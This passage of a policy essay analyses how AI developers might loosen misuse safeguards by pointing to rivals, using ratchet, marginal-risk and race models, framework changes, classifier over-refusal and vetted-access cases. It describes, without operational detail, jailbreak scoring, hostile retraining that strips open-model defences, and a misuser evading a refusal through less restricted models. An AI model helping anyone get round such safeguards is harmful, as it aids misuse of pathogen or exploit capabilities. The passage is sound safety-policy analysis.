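Each company believes it is half a point more protective than its rival, when it is really half a point less protective. Every move sets a new lowest level, and after eight moves the floor has fallen 4 points, from 7 to 3. The fall at each move equals the error minus the margin. If both companies had used a margin of 1.5 points, A would have stopped at 7.5 and the floor would have stayed at 7.

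Even if companies overrate their rivals' safeguards as often as they underrate them, the errors don't cancel out, because a competitor clause allows a company to loosen its own safeguards but doesn't oblige it to tighten them. If A believes that B is at 6, A loosens, but if A believes that B is at 8, A stays where it is.

Williams and colleagues also give reasons to expect more mistakes in that direction. Companies may overestimate their own safeguards or underestimate their competitors', and commercial pressure could strengthen both tendencies. They also seem to lack rigorous methods for measuring how well their own safeguards work. OpenAI has promised to confirm what the rival has done and to share its evidence, but this would help only if outsiders could check the comparison before the next company relied on it.

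### Small increases on a moving baseline

A limit on added risk can fail even when every measurement is correct. Suppose all AI models together are expected to cause 100 units of harm a year, and developers make 30 decisions that each add the full 5% the limit allows. The resulting harm depends on what the 5% is a percentage of.

| Rule for each decision | Harm after 30 decisions |
|---|---|
| It may add 5% to whatever the harm is now | 432 |
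| It may add 5% of the original harm | 250 |
| All 30 together may add 5% of the original harm | 105 |

Under the first rule, harm compounds to about 4.3 times its original level (1.05 multiplied by itself 30 times). Fixing the baseline removes the compounding, but harm still rises to 2.5 times its original level if every decision gets its own allowance. Only a fixed baseline with one shared limit keeps total harm near its original level. These figures illustrate the "boiling frog" problem, which *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* also warns about.

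The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* points out that a developer can also get around a limit by taking smaller steps. A model that would add 20% to total risk breaks a 5% limit, but four releases that each add about 4.7% stay within it and raise the total by the same amount. The post also raises a concern about the number of companies. If ten of them each add 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%, and at that pace it would more than triple in a year.

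A commenter on the post gives an extreme case in which limiting the risk each developer adds would be almost useless. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and a 10% chance of having made it safe by then. The outcome depends on whether the first such system is safe. The chance of catastrophe is about 89% with three developers and about 86% with two, so each developer can truthfully claim to add less than 3 percentage points. A limit of 3 points for each developer would let all three go ahead.

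Open-weight models make the compounding harder to undo, because nobody can recall a model once it is released, so it stays in the baseline for the next release. Raman and colleagues accept that comparing a new model with others already available could be valuable. But they warn that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk, given how many models developers now release each year. They object most strongly to a developer judging each open release by its last one, which they call "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

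### Matching area by area

Standards can fall even if no developer is careless overall. In another hypothetical case, three developers each protect two areas well and one badly.

| | Biology | Cyberattacks | Fraud | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 3 | 8 | 8 | 6.3 |
| Developer B | 8 | 3 | 8 | 6.3 |
| Developer C | 8 | 8 | 3 | 6.3 |
| All three after matching | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A sees that B has weak protection against cyberattacks and C has weak protection against fraud, and lowers its own in both areas to match. B and C then do the same. Each can truthfully say that it only matched a rival where the rival was weaker, and the lowest level of protection in each area is still 3. But a would-be fraudster, who previously had to find out that C was the weakest against fraud, can now use any of the three.

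If the companies had compared their average protection instead, none would have had an excuse to loosen its safeguards. But averages don't reliably show whether a particular capability is available elsewhere, since good protection against fraud does nothing to stop a cyberattack. Comparing one capability at a time is more accurate, but it also permits more loosening. OpenAI's 2025 clause takes this narrower approach, allowing the company to adjust the safeguards it requires "in that capability area".

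Companies could also raise standards by copying one another area by area. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The best company, Anthropic, scored 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%. On 24 of the criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers. Anthropic's promise to try to match a rival's better safeguards encourages this kind of copying, but none of the clauses that permit loosening does.

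### Why developers seldom reverse a step

Suppose that E, the developer that started the decline to 3.5, returns to 8 after a scandal. The other four don't automatically follow, because each can still point to the other three at 3.5. The rule applies only when a company wants to loosen its safeguards, so it gives none of them a reason to tighten, even though the original excuse is gone.

Users also come to expect what a model has let them do. A security firm that has built a product on a permissive model will lose money if the refusals return, and it will complain. Most of the people the refusals would have protected don't know it, so they don't complain. The Hugging Face incident gives some idea of this imbalance, because the refusals that blocked the company's staff drew more attention than the attack itself.

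A developer cannot undo the release of an open-weight model with looser safeguards. In 2026, Tencent and Moonshot could remove cyber functions from new models, but not from copies of earlier ones that people had already downloaded.

A company can restore safeguards on a model it hosts, as Anthropic showed when it tightened Fable 5's safeguards in the summer of 2026. The company needs a strong enough reason to do so, such as government pressure. The claim that safeguards never come back is therefore true only of released weights.

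### Weakest links and races

Economists have studied a problem much like the safeguard floor. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considers public goods, which are things that benefit a whole community whoever pays for them. In the usual case, the community gets the sum of what its members contribute. In a *weakest-link* case, it gets only the smallest contribution:

*X* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ).

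A flood wall that several landowners build in sections is an easy example, since the water comes in at the lowest section.

Hirshleifer shows that a community falls less far short of the amount it needs with such goods than in the usual case, even though one lazy landowner can ruin everybody's work. A landowner who builds a low section can't rely on the neighbours' higher ones, because his own section determines how much water gets in. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that people in experiments behaved much as this theory predicts.

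So a weakest link doesn't by itself cause standards to fall. But the landowner with the low section of flood wall gets flooded, while an AI developer with weak safeguards may keep the revenue and leave most of the harm to others. The weakest-link formula also assumes that every misuser finds the model with the weakest safeguards.

People who all want a high wall can still end up with a low one, because building any section higher than the lowest wastes money. In laboratory versions of the game, each player picks a number from 1 to 7. Everyone gains from a higher minimum, but anyone who picks a number above the minimum earns less than by matching it. Large groups fail to settle on the best outcome, but groups that start small and add a few people at a time can reach it if the newcomers see how the others have played. That is mildly encouraging for an industry with a handful of leading developers,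 but less so for one in which new companies keep entering with open models.

Race models start from competition instead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity, *e*, runs from 0, when they don't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster.

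A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is an additional risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of races it would have won anyway. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the gain and the cost balance at

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if that figure is more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. If the five teams' enmity falls by half, the chance drops to 60%.

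Armstrong and colleagues describe a "persistent ratchet effect", in which each team cuts its precautions a little in response to the others until none can gain by cutting further. Their model better explains why precautions fall than why they stay low, since the equilibrium level rises again if the teams become less hostile. It also concerns a different danger, because only the winner's safety matters in the race, whereas a misuser can pick whichever AI model has the weakest protection.

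Rivals' knowledge of each other also matters, but theorists disagree about how. In the 2013 race model, the chance of disaster with two evenly matched teams rises from 50% to 67% if both know each other's capabilities, because the leader cuts corners when it sees that its rival is close behind. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to sustain a slower pace. The results may differ because teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so neither can hold back on condition that the other does too. Both results are about knowledge of rivals' capabilities. For safeguards, the example of A and B suggests that the harm comes from not knowing what rivals have in place.

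Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and behaved much as the race models predict. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The result is only suggestive, because companies have lawyers, regulators and reputations, and the players didn't. But it raises the possibility that a developer falling behind will be the quickest to conclude that its rivals' safeguards are weak.

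### Whether safeguards have fallen so far

The evidence looks quite different depending on whether one counts the promises in companies' policies or the protection on models in use.

Several companies have weakened their promises. Stelling and colleagues compared successive frameworks from xAI and Google DeepMind, the two companies that updated theirs during the study. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. It also replaced a promise to immediately notify law enforcement with a statement that it "may" do so.

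Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework replaced several specific commitments with general ones. The earlier version named the councils that would review decisions, while the new one refers to an "appropriate governance function". The earlier threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used the rate of progress in 2020–2024 as its baseline and gave a doubling as an example. The new version uses "historical rates", which can change over time. Stelling and colleagues also say the September version was the first to use competitors' risk to justify deployment, but Williams and colleagues trace the idea to the February version.

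The comparison lists only changes that lowered a company's score, so it may miss improvements. Stelling and colleagues also caution that a company might strengthen its internal practice while simplifying what it publishes, or the reverse. They object partly because neither company gave clear reasons for its changes. A revised version of the study contrasts this with Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which dropped the promise to pause but came with a long public explanation.

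OpenAI's April 2025 revision loosened its safety framework in some ways and strengthened it in others. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The revision also introduced Safeguards Reports, which describe how OpenAI designs its protections and checks that they work. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review, called the new document "clearly better" than the old one but still "totally inadequate".

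The safeguards that developers actually use have mostly become stronger. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compiled a table of what the main developers had in place. Anthropic was running Claude Sonnet 4.5 under its ASL-3 protections, which it had first applied to a model that May. OpenAI had released GPT-5 with its "High" safeguards for biology and chemistry, including real-time monitoring by classifiers and action against accounts. xAI had filters for biological and chemical weapons on Grok 4, even though it softened its written commitments that same year.

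In 2026 Anthropic kept its ASL-3 measures and added the new classifier to Fable 5. However, The Decoder mentioned reports in 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4, which would be a change in practice. A table of safeguards also can't show how well they work, only that they exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures but finds limited evidence on their long-term effectiveness.

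None of this settles what has happened to the floor, because leading closed models don't set it. The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Open models sometimes refuse, but *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk by a safeguards researcher, describes current defences failing after dozens of steps of hostile retraining. So the floor is already close to zero for anything an open model can do, at least for misusers with some skill.

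Open models are becoming more capable. GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits in July 2026, but by October GLM-5.3 had built working ones for Firefox. For exploits of that difficulty, the lowest level of safeguards among models that can build them has probably fallen a long way because an open model improved, without any company having to loosen a safeguard or cite a competitor.

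So far, the ratchet is visible in some companies' promises but hardly at all in the protection on their models. Even the weaker promises may have other causes, such as thresholds that proved hard to apply or a less friendly political climate. The weaker wording still matters because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company can hardly violate a sentence that says it "may" do something, so if it later removes the protection too, outsiders will have no broken promise to point to.

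### Whether restraint hands over the lead

Developers reasonably reply, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its policy, that a careful company that falls behind leaves the lead to careless ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage, for example when they delay a release for more testing. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

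The race model offers a rough test of this reply. Suppose two teams have capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, and one, the rival, keeps its safety level at 0.5 whatever happens. The other team can match that level or be more careful.

| The careful team's safety level | Its chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (matches the rival) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.83 | 22% | 43% |
| 1 (takes every precaution) | 12.5% | 44% |

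The reply is partly right, since a team that takes every precaution wins so rarely that relaxing a little would make the world slightly safer. But matching the rival is worse than any amount of extra caution, because a careful team makes the world safer in every race it still wins. The model leaves out factors that could support the reply, such as the safety research a leading company can do or its influence on legislation. It also leaves out advantages of caution. Williams and colleagues mention that high standards can prepare a company for future rules, give it more say in how governments write them, and protect its reputation if something goes wrong.

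The reply also depends on how much the restraint sets a company back. A company that stops training for six months may well lose its lead. A classifier that blocks a narrow set of questions about pathogens uses some computing power and frustrates some biologists, but it is hard to see how it could decide who leads the field. Concern about the lead is therefore a much better reason for refusing to pause unilaterally than for removing such a safeguard. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause in 2026 but kept the classifiers, which is consistent with this distinction.

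## Deciding whether to keep, narrow or drop a restriction

Even a classifier too narrow to make a company lose its lead places some burden on users. Whoever decides whether to keep it needs to know how large that burden is and whether a less burdensome measure would protect people nearly as well.

### What a restriction costs

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier flagged a request, the system sent it to a less capable fallback model. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist complained that these guardrails stopped people from asking about their own health or undergraduate coursework. Anthropic largely accepts the point, and explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it knew the settings would frustrate honest users but chose them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

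A restriction does more damage when users can't see it, because they may rely on a weakened answer when they could have tried another model. Fable 5 also came with hidden safeguards on work to develop leading language models. After protests, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names, so its published scores give a rough estimate of how much the safeguards reduce performance. Fable is the public version, and Mythos, with looser safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, is for vetted users. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on a test of coding tasks and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. The safeguards therefore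 seem to lower performance only slightly in the kind of science tested and rather more in coding, perhaps because ordinary programming resembles hacking more than that science does.

The latest figures on false positives, the harmless requests that a classifier flags, are harder to interpret because they are percentage cuts with no starting rate. Anthropic reported in August that it had cut biology fallbacks on Fable 5 by about 85%, and later that users of its coding tool would see about 60% fewer interventions from the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1. An 85% cut could mean a drop from 20 wrongly blocked questions in every 100 to 3, or from 2 to 0.3. Campbell's 12.2% refusal rate is an absolute figure, but it covers only one student cyber-defence competition.

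Anthropic says the 60% reduction came partly from letting Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, which the earlier safeguards had blocked. That part of the reduction comes from a change in what the company allows, and doesn't show that the classifier got better at recognising harmless requests.

Other costs fall on the developer. It has to run a second AI system to check requests and answers, which uses computing power, and pay people to build the safeguards. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams. A developer may also lose customers to less guarded products, as some security teams' move to open models suggests.

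### What Anthropic changed in biology in 2026

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentioned in August 2026 that Anthropic had "loosened biology safeguards on a public model this year". The reason Anthropic gave was not that a rival had released something similar.

In the change to Fable 5 announced on 7 August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that the model's biology classifier learns from, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* fairly called the change "a rewrite, not a removal". Fable 5 can now explain a lab result, discuss symptoms or help with a biology course. It still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the less capable Opus 5, so professional researchers can't use it for much of their work.

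Anthropic's stated reason was that the old classifier blocked too many harmless questions. A competitor clause would require the same capabilities to be available elsewhere, but Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". The case is therefore not a precedent for loosening a safeguard to match a rival.

A developer can reduce false positives in two ways. In an invented example, a service gets 10,000 biology requests from honest users and 10 from people trying to build a weapon.

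| Classifier | Honest requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | 4,000 | 0 |
| The same classifier, set to be less sensitive | 600 | 3 |
| A retrained classifier that tells requests apart better | 600 | 0 |

Either change would let the developer announce an 85% cut, but only the less sensitive setting reduces protection. Anthropic says it retrained the classifier and verified that the new one would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research. It doesn't give a miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how close the result is to the bottom row.

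Even a well-trained classifier gives less protection when it blocks less. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls them a safety margin. Someone who finds a minor way round the classifier may reach only this margin, where the answers are of little use to an attacker. If the developer shrinks the margin, the same trick may take a user closer to the dangerous material. That added risk seems worth accepting to help people who want to understand their blood tests.

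Anthropic also changed a definition that may matter more than the classifier. According to The Next Web, its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic reported that its models may provide significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. A developer can relax its rules this way without changing any filters, so an assessor should compare a policy's old and new wording as well as the model's refusals.

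### Options between keeping and dropping

A developer has at least four options between blocking a request for everyone and allowing it for everyone. People often argue as if these two extremes were the only choices.

The developer can keep a restriction for the public and lift it for users it has verified. This lets defenders with a legitimate need use a capability before it is safe for everybody. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, while selected users get wider access. Anthropic has separate programmes for security teams and life scientists, and both can give access to Mythos models.

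Vetting also has drawbacks. At first, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so a hospital elsewhere with the same need had to wait. Exemptions can also reach people who haven't been properly vetted. The Next Web reported that for eleven months Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on its platforms for collecting human feedback. About 50,000 people had access, vetted by outside vendors, many of which had weak screening. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging. Anthropic later searched about 133 million exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it said the discovery made it more likely that there were other, similar problems it didn't know about. A developer that lifts a filter for some users needs to monitor them more closely than the rest.

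A developer can answer a doubtful request and monitor what the user does next, instead of refusing. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to look for misuse. Monitoring suits harms that require a long project, because the pattern shows up over many requests, but it is a poor fit for harms that a single answer can cause.

*Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes how Anthropic limited suspicious accounts to older, weaker models, a milder step than a ban. In one case from May 2026, a user linked to a military research institute asked for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. After Claude refused, the user turned to less restricted models through a VPN, which disguises where a connection comes from. Developers can rarely observe this kind of switching, but the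 case doesn't show that the other models helped as much.

The developer can delay a capability for a fixed time, without delaying the whole model, while defenders prepare or engineers improve the safeguards. Anthropic says that waiting for a precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, so it released the model with a crude one and narrowed it later. People with no interest in biology got the model at once, while those who wanted help with biology waited about two months for the first improvement.

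A model can give a partial answer, such as explaining a principle without giving a procedure, or finding a software flaw without writing the code to attack it. For example, Fable 5.1 can look for vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's safeguards send requests for exploits and for penetration testing (simulated attacks on a client's systems) to its Opus models.

Anthropic has since moved that line. The classifier it trained in June blocked a technique for getting Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities. By September it allowed such searches, saying that they help people secure software. Its June tests of weaker models would have supported an available-elsewhere argument for the specific vulnerabilities in that case, but Anthropic again gave a different reason. The later position is easier to justify because it allows useful help for defenders while still withholding the more dangerous step.

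Partial answers are safe only if users can't easily supply the missing part. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed that attackers can combine answers from a strong model and a weak one, so testers should check what people can do with both the partial answer and a good open model.

### Conditions for a loosening that relies on a rival

Sometimes none of these options will serve honest users well enough, and a developer will want to loosen a safeguard because a rival already has. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* accepts that developers must be able to relax their rules, because rules that nobody could relax would have to be lax from the start. But he wants the bar for relaxing them to be much higher than it is now, especially when a company changes a rule because a model is about to break it.

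Seven conditions would make such a step defensible.

| Condition | Failure that it prevents |
|---|---|
| A fixed baseline with a date | The developer compares each step with a market that has itself become riskier, so every step looks small |
| A limit on the risk that all loosenings add together | Many steps that are acceptable alone add up to a large increase |
| An outside check of the rival's capability and safeguards | The developer trusts an advertisement, or overlooks protections it can't see |
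| Public notice, with reasons | Other developers copy a decision that nobody has examined |
| An expiry date | The loosening continues after the facts behind it have changed |
| Restoration if the rival tightens | The developer becomes the weak alternative that others point to |
| A higher bar for anything irreversible | The developer discovers a mistake and can't correct it |

Under the limit on total risk, each loosening leaves less room for later ones. Suppose a developer requires that all its loosenings together add no more than 5 expected successes per 1,000 would-be attackers, compared with the position on 1 January 2026. If relaxing one filter adds 3, the next loosening can add at most 2. If it adds both, a third has to wait until the developer has strengthened something else. There is no neutral way to choose the limit of 5, but stating it in advance makes further exceptions harder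 to justify.

If the decision to loosen a safeguard has an expiry date, the safeguard returns unless somebody shows that the rival's model is still as capable and as unprotected as before. Otherwise, an employee who wants to restore the safeguard must persuade colleagues to annoy customers. The expiry date could follow the schedule of a company's existing reviews. The nonprofit METR, which tests leading AI models, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the EU's Code of Practice. In this sample policy, a hypothetical developer fully reassesses its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Three months might be better for cyber capabilities because open models catch up so quickly.

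Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't make the loosening expire or restore the restriction, so Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set lower capability thresholds for extra precautions on open releases. Some of these researchers work at Z.ai, which releases its models openly, so they had a commercial reason to argue for less caution.

A public notice that explained exactly which requests now get through could help attackers. The developer can publish its reasons and the size of the expected effect, and give the sensitive test results to an outside evaluator. It also shouldn't have to meet seven conditions to make a minor repair. If a developer only wants to stop a classifier from blocking harmless questions, its case doesn't depend on what rivals offer, and the most useful evidence is how many harmful requests the old and new versions miss.

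### What only common rules can do

A developer that meets every condition still can't make a rival do the same. In the earlier example of two equally capable companies with no third source, successful attacks fell from 10 to 2 only if both refused. A rule that binds both companies achieves this and removes each one's fear of losing customers to the other.

Text watermarking is a modest example of this in an area other than misuse. In July 2026, Anthropic and 190 others signed an EU code on marking AI-generated content, which Anthropic says required it to watermark text from models released after 2 August. If only one company did this, it might worry about customers who dislike watermarks, but it has less reason to worry when its competitors have signed too. Such rules still have limits, because people who run an open-weight model themselves can strip out its labels, as Tse and colleagues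 note.

Safety rules for the most capable models don't yet set a comparable minimum. The EU's separate Code on these models requires a company to define levels of risk, decide what is acceptable and apply suitable safeguards before release. But METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe the risk levels or the corresponding safeguards. METR's sample policy includes identity checks for customers who want advanced cyber capabilities as an example of a safeguard, but companies have no common duty to use them.

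California's SB 53 has a similar gap. It requires a large developer to write a framework describing its approach to catastrophic risk, including how it uses national and international standards, but fines for breaking the framework apply only to commitments the developer chose to include.

A real minimum standard would specify a capability and a result that every provider must achieve. For example, a regulator could require that skilled testers with a set budget can't get a hosted model to build an exploit of a certain difficulty. Each company could choose its own methods, and none could cite a rival's weaker safeguards as a reason to fall below the standard, because the rival would be breaking the law. The rule would not cover copies of open models that people already have, or providers in countries without such a law.

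Anthropic is drafting a common standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for ranking *jailbreaks*, techniques that get round a model's safeguards. The draft scores each jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models; how many kinds of attack it works for; how much skill it takes to use; and how easily others could find it. If existing tools already offer similar help, the jailbreak scores lower on the first criterion, but the other three still count. Anthropic wants governments to turn shared rules of this kind into regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. The company would benefit if competitors had to pay for safeguards it already has, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

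### Where the evaluator pledges stand

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could provide the outside checks that competitor clauses lack. The two companies have since followed through on this promise to different degrees.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their findings but can't veto them, and METR can object to the redactions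 in public. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, has less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Apollo, for instance, will have six people inside the company for four months. They can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.

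These arrangements are voluntary, and the companies choose their own evaluators. In September, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund the evaluators.

METR now works with both companies, which is the most promising detail for the available-elsewhere argument. If one company claimed that the other's safeguards were weaker, METR could in principle check without passing either company's secrets to the other. Its planned work at OpenAI, however, is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest training run of its kind and to test how well OpenAI monitors its models. Comparing how well the two companies prevent misuse would need consent from both, or a law requiring it.

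### A textbook chemistry question

A student asks an AI model how organophosphate insecticides kill insects. The answer, found in any pharmacology textbook, is that they block an enzyme that nerves need in order to stop firing. A classifier may flag the question because nerve agents act on the same enzyme.

The restriction fails the first test. Someone with a search engine can find the same explanation in minutes and needs no special skill to understand it, so a would-be attacker gains nothing from the model. This is true however many attackers would switch to another source, and whether the baseline is 2026, 2023 or 1990. But refusing does inconvenience the people who ask, including farmers, nurses and students. If 50,000 of them a year each lose five minutes, that is about 4,200 hours.

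The developer should drop this restriction. The decision needs no expiry date or evidence about a rival, because the explanation will remain available in textbooks. But the classifier should keep running for the rest of the conversation, since the student might go on to ask how to make such a compound more poisonous to people, and the answer to that is not a textbook fact.

### Exploit building that a rival offers

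In another hypothetical case, developer A has a model that can build exploits as well as the best human experts, and offers this function only to vetted security teams. Rival B starts selling a model to anyone with a credit card and says it is just as good as A's. A's sales staff want to open the function to all customers.

They would first have to show that B's model can do the same work. Published scores may not help. On one cyber test, Anthropic lists Mythos 5.2 at 76.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61%, but according to a note below Anthropic's table, each company's score comes from its own set of tasks. The 15-point difference therefore doesn't show which model is better.

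Suppose an independent tester runs both models on the same tasks and finds that B's is slightly worse. Of 1,000 would-be attackers, 10% would succeed with A's model, 8% with B's and 1% with ordinary tools. If A refuses, 80% of the attackers go to B.

| What A does | B's safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the restriction | None | 66 |
| Keeps the restriction | Stop half of the attackers who try B | 38 |
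| Opens the function to everyone | Either | 100 |

Opening the function adds 34 successful attacks if B has no safeguards, and 62 if B's safeguards stop half of the attackers who try B and leave them with ordinary tools. The sales staff might have believed that B had no safeguards because it sells to anyone, without knowing that it also monitors accounts.

Now suppose that 5,000 defenders could use the function and A's vetting already admits 4,500 of them. Opening the function to the public would help only the other 500, so only their benefit counts in favor of opening it. A can help most of them by vetting faster and accepting applicants from more countries, without giving the function to the 1,000 attackers.

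A should keep the restriction for the public, widen verified access and review the evidence again in three months. This recommendation would change if an open-weight model matched A's model on the same exploit-building tasks and ordinary attackers could run it cheaply. Refusing would then stop few attacks, and defenders would need the function more urgently. A could then open access gradually on its own service, with monitoring and an expiry date, but should still not release the weights. For less difficult exploits, such as those GLM-5.3 built for Firefox, the case for opening access is already much stronger.
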